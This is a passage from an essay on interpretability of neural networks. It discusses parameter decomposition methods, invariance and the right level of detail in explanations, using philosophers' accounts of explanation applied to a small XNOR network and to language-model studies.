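For example, the weights into the small network's first hidden layer could be split into two components, one for h₁ and h₂ and one for h₃ and h₄. These components perform the functions of the circuit's first two gates. If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are 0 anyway, so deleting their component changes nothing. If the first pair differs, deleting that component makes the network treat the pair as a match, and the answer flips.

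Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct components they thought they knew. One network represents 40 input features in 10 hidden dimensions, so it has to store them in overlapping directions. APD recovered a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect) but about 6% too short. Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. APD found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of a second function.

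APD needs a lot of memory, because each component takes as much as the whole network, and it is very sensitive to its settings. Researchers also have to choose in advance how many components should be active, which they wouldn't normally know. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each one reads a single weighted sum from a layer and writes it out in fixed proportions. Both components in our example have this form. The first, for instance, reads x₁ − x₂ and writes it to h₁ and h₂ with opposite signs.

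Their method, SPD, trains a second function to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each subcomponent is on each input. SPD then scales down the less important subcomponents by random amounts and checks that the network's output stays the same. This partly tests combinations of removals. On the network with 40 features, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly and the lengths to within about 1%.

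The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions. APD split the weights leading out of its neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD produced 50 subcomponents that work together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a badly chosen setting. But they admit they had been unsure of the correct answer, even though they had designed this toy network themselves.

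### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a successor called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD uses random removals, but it also searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

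They explain why combinations matter with an example much like our table of answers. Suppose we invent a separate component for each training input and choose its weights so that it produces the right output on that input alone. We then add one last component so that all the components sum to the original weights. If we test each input by deleting all the other components at once, this decomposition passes perfectly, but it is only a lookup table. It fails if we delete only some of the other components, because the remaining ones interfere with the output.

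VPD produced 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The table below shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was, as a percentage, when it predicted text equally well.

| Subcomponents in place | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
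|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The difference between 2.71 and 2.94 looks small, but the original model needed the last 88% of its training to achieve it.

The decomposition is much less reliable against a determined search for harmful combinations of subcomponents to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160, and 40.2 after 320. So the method treats some sets of subcomponents as unimportant even though removing them together wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in circuits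 that hardly matter, but they leave open how much robustness is enough.

It is also unclear whether the parts are few enough. Each subcomponent takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so the active ones take between 15 million and 38 million in total. The weights they replace take about 28 million, so the whole decomposition is not clearly shorter than the original. The description is shorter for individual inputs, where 205 subcomponents take at most 3% as many numbers as those weights. But to find out which 205 matter on a new input, we have to run the function that predicts importance, which is a transformer that nobody has explained.

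The parts might also be the wrong size. VPD adds a penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often, because some had turned out to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the sum they read was positive or negative. In the small network, that penalty would favour splitting the comparison of the first pair into one part for h₁ and another for h₂. If we count a part as needed whenever deleting it changes the answer, the penalty on the 16 inputs is 3.17 for two parts, one per pair, and 2.32 for four parts, one per unit, although the average number of parts needed per input is 1 either way. The penalty would therefore favour the copy's units over the circuit's gates. Grouping parts that are active together wouldn't rejoin h₁ and h₂, because they are never active on the same input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled general measure of how simple a part is.

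We should be able to edit separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent involved in predicting emoticons and changed it by hand so that the model would follow an emoticon's first character with "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this case because few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

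*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends the approach to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components. It tests the decomposition on a known circuit that completes sentences about two people by choosing the name that appears only once. The decomposition recovered some of the circuit's connections, and deleting one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. This test is more demanding than one on a toy network, but researchers already understood the behaviour fairly well, and the paper acknowledges that some mechanisms remain mixed together.

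Parts that the model uses on every input may be the hardest to separate, because these methods rely on different inputs needing different parts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes that VPD should be able to separate two such circuits in theory, but may not yet do so in practice.

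## Invariance: what stays true when inputs, context or weights change

An explanation can have few, separable parts and still hold only for the inputs and weights on which someone checked it. A relationship is invariant if it still holds when inputs, background conditions or other parts change. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue that an explanation is deeper when its generalisations hold under a wider range of changes.

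### Depth as a range of changes

One of their examples is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error.

The equation relating water to plant height isn't a law of nature, since it fails if someone pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. But Hitchcock and Woodward count it as explanatory, though only minimally, if it roughly predicts how much taller the plant would grow with moderately more water. A theory of plant physiology would still hold where the equation breaks down, so it would explain the plant's height more deeply. A generalisation that holds under no interventions on its variables, such as the link between barometer readings and storms, doesn't explain anything.

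"Explanatory Generalizations, Part II" describes seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another. For example, it may be more accurate over the same range, cover a wider range, or depend less on how someone brings about a change. The paper suggests that the most fundamental improvement is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height an object falls from to the time it takes to land, but it holds only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also work on Mars, and they show what Galileo's law depends on.

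Invariance in this sense differs from scope, which is the number of systems a generalisation covers. If we join Galileo's law to a law about gases, the combined law covers more systems, but we learn nothing new about falling objects. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in only one snail species. If our generalisations about the two circuits hold under the same interventions, they explain equally well.

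Depth can also conflict with accuracy. An equation fitted to one kind of plant may predict its height better than a general theory of growth does.

### The factor of 199

On inputs of 0 and 1, the XNOR circuit always agrees with the small network. To find out how far the agreement extends, we can let the inputs be any real numbers and read each of the circuit's first two gates as a test of whether its inputs are equal. As before, a and b are the differences within the two pairs, and the network computes

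y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

If both pairs match, a and b are 0, so y is 0 and the network answers "yes". If only one pair matches, say the second, then b = 0 and y = a − 0.99a = 0.01a. This is above zero however small a is, so the network answers "no". The circuit gives the same answer as the network in both cases.

Now suppose that both pairs differ and a is the larger difference. The circuit answers "yes", and the network agrees only if its sum is zero or less:

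a − b ≤ 0.99(a + b)
0.01a ≤ 1.99b
a ≤ 199b.

The circuit matches the network as long as the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller. It mispredicts the network on the input 400, 0, 1, 0, where the correct answer is "yes". The circuit outputs "yes", but the network outputs 2.01, which means "no".

We can also treat the weight as a variable. If the last two output weights are −w instead of −0.99, with w between 0 and 1, the same steps give a limit of

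(1 + w)/(1 − w).

With w = 0, the limit is 1, so the circuit and the network agree about two differing pairs only when the differences are equal. With w = 0.999, the limit is 1,999. No choice of w removes the limit, because at w = 1 the network starts to answer "yes" to everything. The formula shows what the circuit's success depends on, as Newton's laws do for Galileo's. It also shows that the weights can change less when the range of inputs is wider. On inputs of 0 and 1, any w below 1 works, but if the inputs can be any whole numbers from 0 to 9, w has to be at least 0.8.

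Hitchcock and Woodward add that an explanatory generalisation must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, because a formula that is right only at scattered points is no better than a stopped watch. With real-valued inputs, the circuit fails this test whenever exactly one pair matches. On 1, 1, 1, 0, for example, it correctly predicts "no". If we raise the first input to 1.001, neither pair matches, so the circuit predicts "yes", but the network still outputs "no" because the second pair's difference is 1,000 times the first's.

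A short rule is correct for all real inputs: the network answers "no" exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other. However, the rule lacks the circuit's separate gates, which let us tell whether the first pair counts as a match without looking at the second. Under the new rule, a difference of 0.001 is negligible if the other difference is 1 but not if it is 0.1. So extending the range of an explanation can make it less modular.

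If an explanation's depth depended only on the range of inputs and interventions it holds for, an exact copy of the network would be at least as deep as any other explanation.

### Can we compare ranges?

Two ranges are easy to compare if one contains the other, but often neither does. This is true of the circuit and the parity rule described earlier, which predicts "yes" when the inputs add up to an even number. When the inputs are four whole numbers from 0 to 9, the circuit agrees with the network on all 10,000 combinations, and the parity rule agrees on only 5,200. But on 400, 0, 1, 0, the parity rule correctly predicts "no" because the sum is odd, while the circuit's prediction is wrong.

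Woodward accepts that some ranges of invariance can't be ranked against each other. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (Imbert 2013) quotes him as saying that comparing ranges "yields only a partial ordering".

For whole numbers from 0 to 9, we can measure how often the circuit agrees with the network by counting cases. With real numbers, there are infinitely many cases of both agreement and disagreement, so we need to decide how likely each input is. If we draw all four inputs evenly from the same interval, the circuit disagrees with the network on about 0.7% of them. If we draw the first pair from 0 to 1,000 and the second from 0 to 1, it disagrees on about 87%. Neither the circuit nor the network has changed, so the size of the range over which they agree depends on which inputs we expect or care about. Woodward seems to allow for this when he describes better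 explanations as holding under a "larger and more important" set of changes, but the comparison then depends largely on what counts as "important".

### Facts that make no difference

Imbert objects that an explanation can hold under more changes because it contains facts irrelevant to what we want to explain. His example is Kepler's second law, which says that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

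We can derive this from a general theorem about rotation, which uses all of Newton's second law, including how much a given force accelerates an object. We can also use the theorem to work out how the swept area would change if other bodies pulled on the planet or a force acted sideways.

Newton gave a simpler argument. If nothing pulled on the planet, it would travel the same distance in a straight line in each short interval, and the line to the sun would sweep out triangles of equal area. A pull towards the sun shifts the far corner of the next triangle parallel to its base, so its base and height, and therefore its area, stay the same. The areas stay equal however strong the pull is, as long as it points towards the sun.

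Neither explanation is deeper by Woodward's standard, because each answers questions that the other doesn't. Imbert thinks Newton's argument is better because it leaves out the strength of the force. He proposes measuring an explanation's depth by its "strict invariance", the range of circumstances in which it shows that the outcome would still occur.

The small network answers "no" when exactly one pair matches because the output is then (1 − w) times the other pair's difference, which is above zero for any w below 1. The exact value of w, 0.99, is irrelevant here. It does matter to why the network answers "yes" to 3, 0, 1, 0, because that answer requires w to be at least 0.5. Two answers from the same network can therefore depend on different facts about it, as Imbert claims for facts in physics. The full formula covers both answers, but it gives more detail than we need to explain the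 first.

Imbert's measure also gives us a reason to rank the copy below the circuit. An explanation that lists all 36 weights applies only to networks with exactly those weights, while the circuit applies to many others. But strict invariance can't be the only requirement because, as Imbert concedes, it would then make every fact its own best explanation. Woodward's requirement that an explanation answer what-if questions rules out that case.

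Imbert doubts that we can combine the two measures, because answering a wide range of what-if questions requires more information and strict invariance requires less. But he accepts that someone who wants to control a car's path will prefer one relation that covers many situations, even if parts of it are irrelevant to some of them. I think the conflict is smaller once we say what we want to explain. Newton's argument is better for explaining why the areas are equal, and the general theorem for explaining how they would vary.

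### Why predicting one frozen network isn't enough

Geiger and colleagues think we rarely want to explain only what one network does on a fixed list of inputs, because we also care about unseen inputs, further training and open-ended tasks. For example, no benchmark for summarising text covers everything people mean by a good summary.

They illustrate the point about unseen inputs with a child who can solve the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, as in the XNOR circuit, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child still fails, the variable we called "same" recorded at most whether two faces match.

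The circuit can guide us to new cases like this only if the system turns new inputs into values of the same variables, which is why Geiger and colleagues prefer alignment maps that suit the way the system works. They give no test for which maps do, but they suggest that we need to understand how the system learns.

If we include interventions on the weights, we can find out what the network would do with any new weights by putting them into a copy and running it. But this doesn't tell us which weights further training will produce.

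Suppose we continue to train the small network on the 16 binary inputs, changing only the four output weights, with a target output of 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". We use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. When only the first pair differs, k₁ and k₃ are both 1 and the output is 0.01, which is too low, so each step raises the weights on k₁ and k₃ by the same amount. When both pairs differ, the output unit's sum is negative, so ReLU blocks any change. The weights on k₁ and k₃ rise from 1 and −0.99 to 1.495 and −0.495, which add up to 1. The same happens to the weights on k₂ and k₄.

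The circuit still has an IIA of 100% on the binary inputs. But if we repeat the earlier derivation with the new weights, the limit falls from 199 to 1.99. The network now gives the wrong answer to the input 3, 0, 1, 0, which it used to get right. If we had required only an output above zero on "no" inputs, the weights wouldn't have changed. We needed the training data, the target outputs and the rule for updating the weights to predict the new limit, and none of these are in the network's file.

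### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "( [ ] )", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to, either by keeping only their main directions of variation or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

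With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplification kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the network needs on harder inputs. The small network is a simple case of this, since it needs its two weights of −0.99 for the input 3, 0, 1, 0 but not for binary inputs.

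A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified version matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. The XNOR circuit makes the same kind of error on the input 400, 0, 1, 0.

Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce the match. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) reduced agreement with the original model on these words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for other languages.

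The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so the gaps may be a different size in current language models. But the experiments show that an explanation can leave out the details that matter most on new inputs and still lose little accuracy on familiar ones.

### Using causal variables to predict errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether causal variables found on familiar prompts could help predict when a language model would answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, and changed the prompts in ten ways that lowered its accuracy but kept the underlying task the same.

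Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In one task, the language model outputs whether a price lies between two limits, and the high-level model has variables for whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Huang and colleagues run the language model on a new prompt and copy the internal state that should store one of these variables into runs on prompts that the model answers correctly. They then check whether the outputs change as the high-level model predicts. The more often the outputs match these predictions, the higher the method's estimate that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

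They compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUC-ROC scores, which measure how often a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Each cell shows the score on familiar prompts, then the score on changed prompts.

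| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Sentences about two people, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

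On the price task, the probe worked better on familiar prompts but did little better than guessing after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation worked best in eight of the ten changed settings. Its advantage was small on the multiple-choice questions, where the high-level model describes only the questions' shared format, not how the language model works out the answers.

An exact copy wouldn't help much with this problem, because it would give the same answer as the original without showing whether that answer was correct. The causal variables help because they show whether the model is still using the method that worked before. The explanation can still fail on some inputs, but the variables help us find those inputs.

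Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with success at predicting whether the model answers correctly. The two generally rose together, but once IIA was close to 100%, further increases didn't improve prediction. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two candidate variables have similar IIA, we might prefer the one that better predicts the model's behaviour.

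The method only works if someone has already proposed a high-level model, and Huang and colleagues located the variables with linear maps, which may miss some.

### What evidence would support a wider claim?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many findings fail on new inputs because the original evidence never supported claims that broad. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they consider and the set of explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence.

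They compare this last set to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by sight or weight, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, we can't distinguish the parity rule from the circuit using the small network's answers to binary inputs, but we can using its answer to 2, 0, 1, 1. If positive reviews in the data are always about films and negative ones about restaurants, we can't tell whether a variable inside a language model records sentiment or topic unless we have examples in which one changes and the other doesn't.

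Joshi and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the question at the lowest level is whether some internal state correlates with refusal. At the second level, it is whether changing that state changes how often the model refuses. At the highest level, it is whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Success at the second level supports a claim about the prompts and interventions researchers tested, but not about new ways of getting around the refusal.

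A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could interpret about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. The study attributes this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable results. Its finding depends on how verbs such as "encodes" were assigned to the three levels, so it measures how claims are worded, not how many of them fail on new inputs.

They also say that researchers can't verify most claims at the highest level without controlled supervision. This seems too strict when the claim is about particular units in a deterministic network, because we can rerun the same prompt with those units changed. It is more convincing when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, since we first need to know which internal states count as honest.

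### Explanations shared across networks

Another test is whether one explanation fits several networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm.

One test of whether two networks use the same algorithm starts by making variants of each network, altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. The test then compares a variant's internal states with those of its parent and of the other network, measuring how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a variant should be about as likely to be closer to the other network as to its parent. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if variants are always closer to their own parents.

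The first test of the method used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 networks made for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. For networks with different algorithms, average congruity was 0.43 when both algorithms sorted but only 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

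They then applied it to language models that complete sentences about two people. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so on this task, an explanation of the smallest might also apply to the largest, although a copy of the smallest would not, because the two models' parts don't correspond one-to-one.

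Hitchcock and Woodward would call this an increase in scope, which doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. But scope and invariance are largely the same for two networks with the same architecture, because we can turn one network into the other by changing its weights. For example, if we double the weights into h₁ and h₂ in the small network and halve the weights out of them, every answer stays the same. The circuit still fits with the same alignment map, but a copy of the old network would now give the wrong values for h₁ and h₂. If an explanation fits many networks trained from different random initial weights, that is evidence that it would still fit after retraining.

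The evidence from language models is more limited. Sun and Toneva tested only a few models on this task, and they can't explain why two of the Pythia models somewhat resembled GPT-2 models. They also had to know which parts of each model lay outside its circuit to make the variants, so someone still has to find the larger model's circuit before the method can show that the smaller model's explanation applies to it.

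## Grain: how much detail an explanation should contain

An explanation that fits several networks has to leave out whatever differs between them. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation should omit, and why. Their standard example is Stephen Yablo's 1992 case of a pigeon that pecks at red targets and no others. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet, or because it was red. Most people prefer "red", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

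Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it contains just enough detail to account for the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, examines the version that Woodward later proposed, which has two clauses:

- (a) the explanation gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different;
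- (b) it gives only that information, so no change in the value of the cause leaves the effect as it was.

A variable with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies both clauses. If the values are "scarlet" and "not scarlet", the explanation violates clause (a), because it wrongly implies that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson target. If there is a separate value for every shade, the explanation violates clause (b), because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

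We can ask the same question about the small network. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ and the network answers "yes". If the first pair had matched and the second had stayed the same, the network would have answered "no". So we could explain the "yes" by saying that h₁ was 1 and h₂ was 0, which corresponds to "scarlet", or that the first pair differed, which corresponds to "red".

The hypothesis that h₁ alone carries the result for the first pair is a case of "scarlet or not scarlet", because h₁ is 1 only when the first pair is 1, 0. The hypothesis wrongly implies that changing the pair to 0, 1 would change the answer. An exact copy of the network does not have this error, but it has a separate value for every state of h₁ and h₂, so it violates clause (b). If that clause is a fair requirement, it is a reason to rank the circuit above the copy.

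### Franklin-Hall's argument

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't pick out the right level of detail. The difficulty arises because Woodward lets anything that can take at least two values count as a variable.

A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" satisfies both clauses, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect. By this standard, "scarlet rather than cyan" is as good an explanation as "red rather than not red". We can always construct a variable like this by describing the actual cause in as much detail as we like and contrasting it with one equally detailed state that would have changed the effect. In the network, we could contrast h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 with h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.

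The explanation "scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out all other colours. Franklin-Hall therefore considers also requiring exhaustivity, which means that the values of the cause should cover every circumstance in which the effect, or its absence, might come about. This requirement favours "red" over "scarlet rather than cyan". But if the pigeon would also have pecked if tickled or fed, exhaustivity favours "red, or tickled, or fed" even more, because that cause covers more circumstances than "red".

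The same thing happens with ordinary scientific explanations, because almost any event could have come about in several ways. If there are few rabbits this year because there were many foxes last year, exhaustivity requires us to cite "many foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". Ecologists would reject this explanation because it gives almost no information about what happened.

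Stability, however, might be a reason to prefer more specific causes. A relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red targets make the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and its visual pathways are intact. If the cause is instead "red, or tickled, or fed", the relationship also depends on the conditions under which tickling and feeding make the pigeon peck, so it is less stable.

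However, we can write the conditions into the cause, as in "red with enough light, or tickled with the relevant nerves intact, or fed with enough air for the smell to travel". If we include every condition, the resulting variable meets all three requirements by satisfying both clauses of proportionality, covering every circumstance and depending on no background conditions. But it tells us only that the pigeon was in one of the circumstances in which it pecks. Franklin-Hall remarks that, by these standards, explaining opium's effects by its "dormitive virtue" is flawed partly because it includes too much detail.

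The equivalent for the network is "the first hidden layer was in some state that yields 'yes'". Inputs of 0 and 1 put this layer in nine states, five that yield "yes" and four that yield "no". Written out, the cause is "both pairs differ or both pairs match". A difference in the first pair leads to "yes" only if the second pair also differs, but this cause already includes that condition.

This vacuous cause is the one-variable model from earlier, whose alignment map does nearly all the computation. Even counting the map, the model is slightly shorter than the circuit, so its length doesn't rule it out here.

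Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists (philosophers who share Woodward's approach) need to restrict which variables an explanation can use. They could allow only "natural" properties, a notion from David Lewis's metaphysics, but it is hard to say which properties are natural without just copying the sciences. John Campbell suggests preferring variables that we can currently manipulate. That wouldn't help with a network, because anyone with its file can put the hidden layer into any state.

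### Finding what would have changed the outcome

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists shouldn't accept exhaustivity in this form. They hold that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, but doesn't have to list every way the outcome could have come about.

The explanation "the pigeon pecked because the target was red" includes all the information in "because the target was scarlet rather than cyan", since any change to cyan is a change to a colour that isn't red. It also covers the other colours. But "because the target was red, or the pigeon was tickled, or it was fed" leaves out the fact that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. To make all three conditions false, we would also have to make sure that nobody tickled or fed the pigeon.

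Blanchard therefore distinguishes between alternatives, which exclude each other, and distinct circumstances, which can occur together. A target can't be scarlet and crimson at once, but a pigeon can see a red target while someone tickles it. An explanation scores higher on his version of exhaustivity only by covering more alternatives.

This removes the reason to prefer "red, or tickled, or fed", but doesn't make it worse than "red". To rank it below "red", Blanchard adds a principle called Specificity. Other things being equal, an explanation that cites X is better than one that cites only "X or Z" if changing X would have changed the outcome and changing Z wouldn't have. "Red, or tickled, or fed" suggests that we might have prevented the peck by stopping someone from tickling the pigeon, but nobody was tickling it.

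Specificity also rules out some causes that are too broad. We can make the network answer "yes" to any input by holding y at 0. So on the input 1, 0, 1, 0, we could explain the "yes" by citing "the first pair differed, or someone held y at 0". But "the first pair differed" is the better explanation, because nobody held y at 0 and preventing it would have made no difference.

But Specificity doesn't rule out the vacuous cause, "any state that yields 'yes'", because the states it covers are alternatives, like two shades of red: the two pairs can't both match and both differ. Blanchard's version of exhaustivity therefore favours the vacuous cause over "both pairs differed rather than only the second", for the same reason that it favours "red" over "scarlet rather than cyan". His principles don't rank the vacuous cause against "the first pair differed". Exhaustivity doesn't favour the vacuous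 cause here, because we can't infer from it what would happen if we changed only the first pair. Specificity doesn't apply, because a difference in the first pair isn't enough for a "yes" on its own.

Blanchard limits his account to single events. He thinks it is fine to list all the causes when someone asks why pigeons peck in general. Similarly, "both pairs match or both differ" is a good answer to the question of when the network outputs "yes", although it leaves out how the network computes this.

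### Keeping separate causes separate

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts Franklin-Hall's point about scarlet and cyan and replaces his own principle. His new principle is that when two explanations of the same effect use different variables, we should, other things being equal, prefer the one that more fully represents what the effect depends on. "Red" is therefore better than "scarlet rather than cyan", which leaves out all the other colours.

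The new principle has no equivalent of clause (b). Woodward dropped it because of an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a variable Y is 6 whenever X is 3 or 22. It would be strange to criticise an explanation that cites X = 3 just because X = 22 would have had the same effect. But without clause (b), a variable with a separate value for every shade is as good as "red", as long as the explanation says which shades make the pigeon peck.

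Woodward accepts this result. The concession is significant here because proportionality no longer ranks the circuit above the copy. Both fully represent how the answer depends on the first hidden layer when the inputs are 0 or 1. Blanchard isn't convinced that the example requires us to give up clause (b), but leaves the matter open.

Woodward replies that "red, or tickled, or fed" combines three variables into one. He treats variables as distinct if every combination of their values is logically possible. With three separate variables, we can work out that blindfolding the pigeon would stop it from responding to red targets but not to tickling. We lose this information if we combine them, so the new principle favours keeping them separate.

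The same reasoning excludes the vacuous cause if we start with the circuit's variables. B₁ and B₂, which represent whether each pair matches, can take all four combinations of values. If we know both values, we can predict what happens when only one pair changes, which we can't do if we know only that the layer is in a state that yields "yes".

### Detail that makes no difference

Woodward justifies leaving out detail by appealing to conditional irrelevance. Let E be the effect, X a set of coarse variables and Y a set of more detailed ones. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if:

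1. some interventions on X change E;
2. some interventions on Y change E;
3. once we have fixed X, no further change in Y that is consistent with X changes E.

The positions and speeds of a gas's molecules affect its large-scale behaviour. But once we fix variables such as temperature and pressure, almost any arrangement of molecules consistent with them leads to the same behaviour. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff point out that if nature weren't like this, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer.

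This condition is stricter than requiring several detailed states to correspond to one coarse state. We can group any hidden states under one label, but we still have to check that the differences between them don't matter.

Suppose the small network's inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Together, the units h₁ and h₂ then have 19 possible states, one when the first pair matches and 18 when it differs. The same is true of h₃ and h₄, so the layer has 361 possible states. The answer depends only on whether each pair matches, so we can replace the 361 states with four combinations of "same" and "different".

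Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what we want to explain. If only the first pair differs, the size of the difference doesn't affect the answer, which is always "no", but it does affect the numerical output y, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.09. A detail can also become relevant when the inputs change, as the size does here when one difference is more than 199 times the other. Woodward allows weaker forms of conditional irrelevance that hold for almost all values, or over a large range that includes the most likely ones.

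When the condition holds, the coarse explanation is no worse than the detailed one, but this doesn't make it better. Woodward does have another reason to want more than a detailed theory, which is that an explanation must show how the effect depends on its causes, not just imply it. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which we can presumably derive it. Someone with a copy of the network is in a similar position. (Whether such reasons are merely pragmatic is a separate question.)

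Conditional irrelevance doesn't rule out the vacuous cause because, given that the layer is in a state that yields "yes", no other detail about the layer can change the answer. This is true by definition, and we can construct a variable like this for any network. It holds even for the input 400, 0, 1, 0, on which the circuit fails.

### Grouping states by their effects

Another approach is to derive the coarse variables from the effects of interventions. Woodward mentions related work by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, who developed a machine-learning framework called causal feature learning. It groups together detailed states that have the same effect on the outcome when we bring them about.

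Philosophers have since used this idea to define proportional causes. A value of a variable has a determinate effect if every detailed way of bringing it about gives the same result, or the same probability of each result. "Not scarlet" doesn't have a determinate effect, because the target could be crimson or cyan, which have different effects. The proportional cause is the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects.

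This solves the problem of scarlet and cyan, because "red or not red" is coarser and its values also have determinate effects. It also gives a reason to prefer coarser variables. If making a target red rather than another colour always makes the pigeon peck, then making it scarlet rather than cyan does too. The reverse doesn't follow, so the claim about red is more informative.

However, the result depends on which states we start with. If we consider only colours, the proportional cause of pecking is "red". If we also include tickling and feeding, it is "red, or tickled, or fed". Similarly, if we start with all nine states of the network's first hidden layer, we get the vacuous cause again, with the five states that yield "yes" in one group and the four that yield "no" in the other.

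We get a better result if we first divide the layer into two groups of units, with h₁ and h₂ in one and h₃ and h₄ in the other. Each unit is 0 or 1, and we treat two states of h₁ and h₂ as equivalent if they lead to the same answer for every setting of h₃ and h₄. The state in which h₁ and h₂ are both 0 then forms one class, and the other three states form another. These classes give the repaired version of the circuit's alignment map. Once we know which units belong together, the method can work out what counts as "same" and "different".

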